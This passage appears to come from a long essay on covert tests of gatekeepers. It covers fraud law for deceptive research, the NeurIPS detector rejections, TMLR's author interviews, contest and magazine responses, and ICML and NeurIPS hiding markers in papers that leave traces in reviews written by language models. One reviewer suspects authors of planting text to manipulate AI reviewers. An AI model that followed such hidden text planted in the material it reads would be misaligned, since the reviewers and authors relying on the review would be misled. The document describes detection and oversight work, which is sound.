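Most gatekeepers enforce their rules themselves. A journal can reject a paper, retract it or refuse the author's future work. Contest organisers can disqualify an entrant and ask for the prize back. The Sony organisers might have been able to do so under the warranties Eldagsen gave them, and picoCTF's organisers under their rule that entrants solve problems themselves.

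Website operators can also sue over breaches of their terms of service, which routinely forbid things researchers need to do, such as creating false accounts. According to Xiao and colleagues, a researcher may be able to argue that the terms are unenforceable, or that the breach caused almost no loss. A lawyer may advise a client to break a contract when the likely cost is low and the research is valuable.

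Researchers used to worry that breaking a website's terms could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, ruling that people who have permission to use a system do not violate the Act merely by using the system for a purpose its owner dislikes. The owner can still close their accounts, and researchers have little defence against that. Meta, for instance, suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who had studied political advertising on its platform.

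### Fraud law and deceptive research

Xiao and colleagues argue that security researchers have overlooked fraud law because they worry less about hacking law than they once did. Many researchers assume that an ethics board also checks whether a study is legal, but that is not its job. The US wire fraud law is the broadest of the fraud laws the paper discusses. A prosecutor has to prove a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communications such as the internet, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded.

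The battery team sent a deceptive "no" over the internet, and the deception was probably material, since the journal might have rejected the paper if the team had answered truthfully. It is much less clear that the team took any property, as wire fraud requires. The Supreme Court limited wire fraud to traditional property interests in 2023, so neither the journal's embarrassment nor its lost chance to decide with all the facts counts.

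Reviewers' time might count as property. In a 2020 case about officials who had closed traffic lanes to punish a mayor, the Supreme Court accepted that employees' labour can be property, but only if obtaining it is an aim of the scheme, not a side effect. A company that submits a paper to get a free evaluation is, in a sense, aiming to obtain labour. But volunteer reviewers do not work for the journal as employees do, and a prosecutor would have to stretch the law a long way to treat obtaining their free labour as a crime.

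A contest with a cash prize is riskier, because an entrant who lies about using AI in order to win the money is trying to obtain it by deception. A tester who plans to refuse the prize has a good answer to that accusation, especially with a dated record of the plan. More generally, Xiao and colleagues advise researchers not to gain anything of value from a deception and to pay the normal price for any service they use.

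Paying the full price does not fully protect someone from a fraud charge. When Xiao and colleagues wrote, courts disagreed about whether lying to get a deal is fraud if the other side receives everything it bargained for. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that a person who obtains money or property through a material lie can be guilty even without intending any economic loss. The ruling makes their warning about fraud somewhat stronger.

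#### What undercover reporters have won and lost

Courts have dealt with deception in the public interest, mostly by journalists. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim against ABC, whose undercover investigators had taken hidden cameras into an eye clinic, finding that a scheme to expose bad practices publicly is not fraudulent. That reasoning would help someone who tests a journal suspected of printing anything for a fee. It would help a company less if the company submitted a paper to show off its product, because it would not be exposing anybody's bad practices.

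The US Constitution's protection of free speech also gives covert testers some protection. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down Idaho's ban on lying to enter farms and other food producers, but upheld its ban on lying to get a job there. Another court that year recognised a free-speech interest in "harmlessly misrepresenting" one's identity to websites for research. But undercover activists who used false identity documents to get into a Planned Parenthood conference had to face claims under an anti-racketeering law, so a tester who invents an author is on safer legal ground than one who forges identity documents for that author.

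The best-known prosecution of this kind concerned Aaron Swartz, who downloaded many academic articles from the digital library JSTOR. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud as well as hacking, alleging that he had disguised his computer's identity to avoid detection. Courts have given little clear guidance on when deceiving a machine rather than a person, as he did, counts as fraud. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use the hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not cover fraud.

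Xiao and colleagues worry that the law is vague enough for an official or a company to threaten someone whose findings are unwelcome, and that universities, funders and publishers may back away from deceptive studies long before a court rules on them. They do not show that courts regularly convict researchers of fraud for such studies. A company can afford lawyers and may accept the risk, and a tenured professor has some protection, but a graduate student on a visa might have to leave the country after a conviction.

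Permission removes most of this danger if the tester gets it in writing and without lying. A gatekeeper can also give permission in advance to anyone who follows stated conditions, as software companies do when they offer rewards for reporting security flaws. Those offers often require testers to keep their findings secret or wait a long time before publishing, so a researcher who plans to publish every result should read the conditions before accepting.

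## How institutions have responded

Institutions have responded to covert tests by repairing their checks, punishing the tester or carrying on as before. The agency that Max Weiss tested said it had added safeguards, the Linux developers banned a whole university, and the federal insurance marketplace was still approving GAO's invented applicants about ten years after GAO's first test.

### Reforms after Bohannon and SCIgen

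The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) listed 183 of the 304 publishers that John Bohannon tested in 2013. In March 2014 it introduced stricter criteria and required every indexed journal to reapply. Two years later it removed about 3,300 journals that had not submitted a valid application. Bohannon's article at most made this reform more urgent, because DOAJ had published a draft of the new criteria in June 2013, four months before the article appeared. The response of OASPA, an association of open-access publishers, is easier to attribute to him. Within weeks of the article, it ended the membership of two publishers whose journals had accepted his test paper.

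A journal can describe its reviewing well on a form and still do it badly. Someone would have to send another obviously flawed paper to the journals that stayed in the index to find out whether they now reject more bad papers.

Publishers were much slower to deal with SCIgen. The MIT students got "Rooter" accepted in 2005, but Springer and IEEE did not withdraw their 120 or so SCIgen papers until 2014, after the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé searched for them and reported his findings to the publishers. The next year Springer released a free program, developed with Labbé, that recognises such papers. Both responses followed Labbé's search of the published literature, and the prank contributed mainly by giving him something to look for. The program is little use against text from modern language models, which don't write from SCIgen's fixed grammar.

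### The NeurIPS detector rejections

Institutions built more ambitious defences in 2026, but errors in some of them harm honest authors. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, its chairs required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) then checked the submissions with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and desk-rejected 178 of 969 (18.4%). The chairs asked for evidence about another 123, such as a version history showing that the authors had developed the content before an AI edited it.

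Pangram divides a paper into passages and scores it by the share it flags. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. A few AI-written sentences might be enough to get a long passage flagged, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The main reason to be uneasy about the calibration is that changing this one setting had such a large effect.

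The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

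The chairs have good evidence that Pangram seldom mistakes purely human papers for AI work. They ran it at its usual setting on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and none scored as high as 50%. The evidence is weaker for human writing that an AI has edited within the rules. The chairs tried various permitted kinds of editing on ten short passages, and Pangram flagged none of the results, but a detector that wrongly flagged 26% of such passages would still clear all ten about one time in 20. Pangram also misses some AI writing. Of ten papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write, three scored below 90% with the shorter passages.

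The rule behind the 22 rejections is the hardest to defend. An author who wrote every word would truthfully deny using AI, and that denial could lower the score needed for outright rejection from 90% to 50%. The chairs presumably wanted to punish false declarations, but their only evidence that a declaration was false was the detector's score. Authors rejected under this rule also had no ordinary right of appeal, whereas those who admitted using AI and scored 85% could usually send in evidence.

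Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, calls it bad practice to reject a paper as AI-written based only on a detector's result, and writes that people check every such case by hand. By that standard, the 77 rejections that required only a high score are doubtful, even if most were correct.

A detector may also be right that AI wrote a paper without showing that reviewers should be spared it. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose that 40% of authors do their own thinking and much of the writing, 40% leave both mostly to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups. The chance that a flagged author also left the thinking to AI is 40/(40 + 20), or two in three.

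If wrongly rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as letting a bad one through, rejecting becomes worthwhile when the chance that a paper is bad reaches two in three. If the third group makes up 25% of authors and the first only 35%, a flagged paper's chance of being bad falls to 62%, and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection. Jessica stresses that these shares are guesses, but she still thinks the large number of questionable AI papers currently does science more harm than discouraging people from writing with AI would.

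This calculation is more relevant to whether the rule was wise than to whether the chairs applied it correctly. An author who had an AI write the paper broke the rule even if the ideas were original. NeurIPS concedes that authors who use AI responsibly often can't be distinguished from those who don't. It puts the burden of proof on authors because reviewers would otherwise have to do the checking.

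### TMLR's interviews with authors

Nihar Shah's interviews at TMLR test whether authors understand their papers, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them. He contacted ten authors and interviewed seven. Three failed on the basics, three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details, and one answered every question. Of the remaining three, one withdrew the paper, one was too busy to talk and one missed the appointment.

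The author who answered every question admitted a serious error in one of the paper's main conclusions. TMLR rejected all ten papers but allowed this author to submit a corrected version. Interviews therefore can't replace review, because an author can understand a paper that is wrong. Two of the authors who had failed to answer basic questions later emailed answers, which Pangram rated as entirely AI-generated.

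Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, according to 机器之心, which is too slow for a journal whose submissions had tripled in a year. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 an automated system, greCAPTCHA, will interview some submitting authors before full review. Shah and his colleagues tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper to him beforehand, and scored 1.3 on it and 51 on his own.

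The system is far less reliable than that example suggests. At best, it misjudged about 20% of people, so one genuine author in five could fail. If TMLR interviewed 100 authors and 90 of them knew their papers, about 18 of those 90 would fail, along with at most ten who didn't know theirs, so most of the failures would be mistakes. That share would be much smaller if TMLR interviewed only people it already had reason to doubt. Participants also complained that the marking was rigid, that co-authors had done the parts they couldn't explain, and that typing speed and fluency in English might affect the result.

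Interviews mainly stop people who submit work they have not read, and would not necessarily stop a covert demonstration. Autoscience's staff had reviewed Carl's code and rerun its experiments, so they could probably have answered questions about its papers. This is reasonable, because someone who can explain and defend a paper can also take responsibility for it.

### Contests and magazines

In July 2026, Chinese contests withdrew prizes from AI entries after members of the public noticed what the judges had missed. Li (2026), in *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*, describes a calligraphy competition in Dongguan that had given second prize to a piece with suspiciously uniform characters and identical punctuation marks. The organisers confirmed that an AI had made it and removed it from the list of winners. In Hohhot, a picture of three resting street cleaners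 won first prize in a photography contest before people online pointed out the garbled lettering on their uniforms. The organisers cancelled the award and suspended the event.

The organisers in Dongguan and Hohhot punished the entrants, whereas the organisers of the Sony awards had been willing to let Boris Eldagsen keep his prize, which he refused. The Chinese cases also show that a contest has little need for a covert tester once it publishes its winners, because thousands of people will examine them for free. This public scrutiny works for pictures with visible mistakes, but less well for short stories, where readers have only the style and a detector's score to go on.

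In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the literary magazine The Martello Journal apologises for publishing a piece that its editors are now "very confident" an AI wrote. On 30 November, anonymous tipsters sent the editors an analysis of the contributor's other work. The editors then reread the piece and ran it through two detectors, alone and alongside human writing, and both flagged it each time. The contributor denied using AI but could produce no notes or drafts, and suggested that a grammar checker might have caused the flags.

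The editors argue that two detectors with tiny error rates are extremely unlikely to agree by mistake so often. That would be true if the errors were independent, but a writer's style or a grammar checker could mislead both detectors in the same way every time. Testing human writing as well was a good precaution, though it can't rule this out. The editors were cautious enough not to name the contributor.

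The editors also left the piece in the magazine, even though the contributor asked them to withdraw it. One reason was that their guidelines had never banned AI, and they did not want to apply a rule retroactively. They think the piece got past them partly because it flattered their views. That is useful for an editor to learn, and they learned it from a tip, without anyone having to set up a test.

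Editors of science magazines have become warier for a different reason. In June 2026 the magazine Science published an article under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British journalist, and removed it three months later, after discovering that an impostor had submitted it. The impostor had relied heavily on AI, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026). Science had checked the article's facts, which were accurate, but had not checked who wrote it.

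Such frauds hurt newcomers the most. Brendan Maher, the features editor of Nature, had received a pitch from the same impostor and said that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. Undark, another science magazine, made people tick a box to confirm that they had read its ban on AI writing, but AI-written pitches kept arriving. When an editor there insisted on speaking to one writer, the writer did not know the material in her own pitch. A phone call seems a better check than a tick box, but editors can't phone everybody, and the calls will fall to writers without a reputation.

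### Concealed tests of reviewers

Some conference organisers have also begun to deceive their reviewers. In 2026 both ICML and NeurIPS hid markers in the papers they sent to reviewers that could leave a recognisable trace in a report written by a language model. The reviewers were volunteers and the organisers had not told them about the markers, so these tests raise the same questions about consent, notice and proportion as a hoax.

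#### What ICML found

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML caught 506 reviewers using language models after they had agreed not to. They had used them in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the person reviewing others' work in exchange for that paper's review had broken the rule.

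The organisers checked every flagged review by hand and calculated a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review under the ban. Detectors of writing style offer no such guarantee. The method is more likely to miss violations, because anyone who knows about a marker can work around it. In the later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model. The 506 reviewers are about 3% of ICML's 17,000, so unless very few reviewers were under the ban, the markers missed most of the rule-breaking. They could not have detected some of it anyway, such as asking a model to explain a paper.

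#### Consent and notice

ICML has a good case that reviewers consented to the rule. It let them state a preference and did not apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the looser policy. It had also warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. Nobody had agreed to the markers, but people who accept a rule and a penalty can expect somebody to check. The journals Bohannon tested, by contrast, had made no agreement with him.

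News of the markers was public for almost the whole review period, and ICML still used them to catch hundreds of people. This counts against the claim that any warning ruins a test. Some reviewers will have missed the news, and others may have taken more care because of it, but ICML could evidently have said in its instructions that it would check for AI use and still have caught many careless reviewers.

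At NeurIPS the secrecy harmed a bystander, at least briefly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found a hidden marker in the first paper he was reviewing and assumed that its authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers. According to The Transmitter, he rejected the paper and reversed his decision only after finding a marker in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss it online. A sentence about the markers in the instructions to reviewers would have prevented this. The organisers have told reviewers who write to them not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who reject a paper without writing to them will not get that message.

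Auer also objected in principle that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship on which reviewing depends. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found markers in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. She thinks conferences blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the visible part of a larger problem. Shah, who led the work at ICML, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". He is not a neutral witness, but it is plausible that authors were tired of AI-written reviews.

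#### Proportion

The organisers' hidden marker takes almost none of an honest reviewer's time, whereas a hoax takes hours. Their penalties are more severe, though, because a hoaxer can embarrass an editor but cannot reject anyone's paper. ICML's penalty also affected co-authors who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing. It was uneven as well, since 398 of the 506 reviewers had papers rejected, while the other 108 lost none because they were not reviewing on behalf of an active submission.

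It is also unclear how much harm the offence did. ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the ban or to the looser policy, and Dudík reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5–7% longer. So many people ignored the ban that the comparison is weak evidence of what a fully obeyed ban would do. But it doesn't support the idea that the rule protected good papers from bad decisions, and Agarwal and colleagues don't argue that it did. They say they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews, and they defend the penalties as a way to protect trust.

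That is a fair reason to remove a reviewer who breaks a promise, but a weaker reason to reject a co-author's paper. The best argument for the harsher penalty is that each paper's authors had nominated the reviewer, so they were partly responsible for choosing a conscientious one.

After its test, ICML explained what it had done much better than most testers do. It published the numbers, the method and the method's limits while reviewing was still under way, and eight days later it corrected a mistake in its count of the affected reviewers. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss its markers in detail without making them less effective. That may be true during reviewing, but until NeurIPS publishes its results, outsiders can't tell how many reviewers it caught or how many it wrongly accused.

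### What another covert test could still teach

Most of these responses have little to do with covert demonstrations of AI. NeurIPS and ICML explained their rejections without mentioning one. TMLR acted after single-author submissions rose to 13 times their earlier number and its desk-rejection rate went from about 6% in 2023 to about 53%. ICLR decided to desk-reject 2026 papers that made extensive use of language models without disclosing it, and gave false claims and invented references as reasons. The flood of AI-written papers is enough to explain these policies, although they came after the ICLR workshop dispute of March 2025. Some of the measures are not new. ICLR has always revealed authors' names once reviewing ends, and for 2027 it only gives an additional reason.

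The flood has also made a demonstration less informative. In early 2025, an AI-written paper that passed workshop review was news because many people doubted that it could happen. Editors in late 2026 take it for granted. TMLR now intends to treat research that somebody could produce with a few generic prompts as a class project, and to expect much more of a submission. A company that covertly placed such a paper elsewhere would be demonstrating a capability that TMLR's editors already account for in their standards.

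Real examples can also show that gatekeepers miss bad work. 机器之心 cites a Columbia University study of biomedical papers in the archive PubMed Central. About four in 10,000 papers contained at least one invented reference in 2023, and about 57 in 10,000 did by early 2026. Journals had published many of the papers with invented references, and these were not submitted as covert demonstrations.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with unfinished or admittedly made-up content. One describes its figures as "simulated placeholder results" to be replaced with real ones. Shah warns that the list does not establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. It also does not show that reviewers would accept the papers. But the papers disclose their problems about as plainly as a hoax could, and ICLR can learn how reviewers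 respond to them without planting anything.

Testers face more risk than they used to. The preprint site arXiv now bans all of a paper's authors for a year if the paper contains clear proof that they did not check an AI's output, such as an invented reference. A tester who makes that mistake will look the same as a cheat and has no obvious claim to better treatment.

A new covert test would still have value if it measured a defence that nobody has measured properly. NeurIPS relied on trials of ten AI-written papers and ten short passages when it rejected 178 papers. A useful study would measure how Pangram scores several hundred papers whose authors fully recorded their writing process, and how many AI-written papers score below the threshold after an hour of human editing. TMLR could test whether a person who spends a day studying an AI's paper can pass the automated interview. The organisers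 can commission this work themselves, with paid participants and human papers for comparison. An outsider who gets one paper past the detector learns only that it is possible, which the chairs' own trials had already shown.

Repeating a test with the same method can also show whether an institution has improved, as GAO's tests of the insurance marketplace did. Someone could test open-access publishing this way by sending papers like Bohannon's to journals that DOAJ has kept since tightening its rules. DOAJ could authorise the test in advance, and would learn more from it than from another announcement that an AI had deceived someone.
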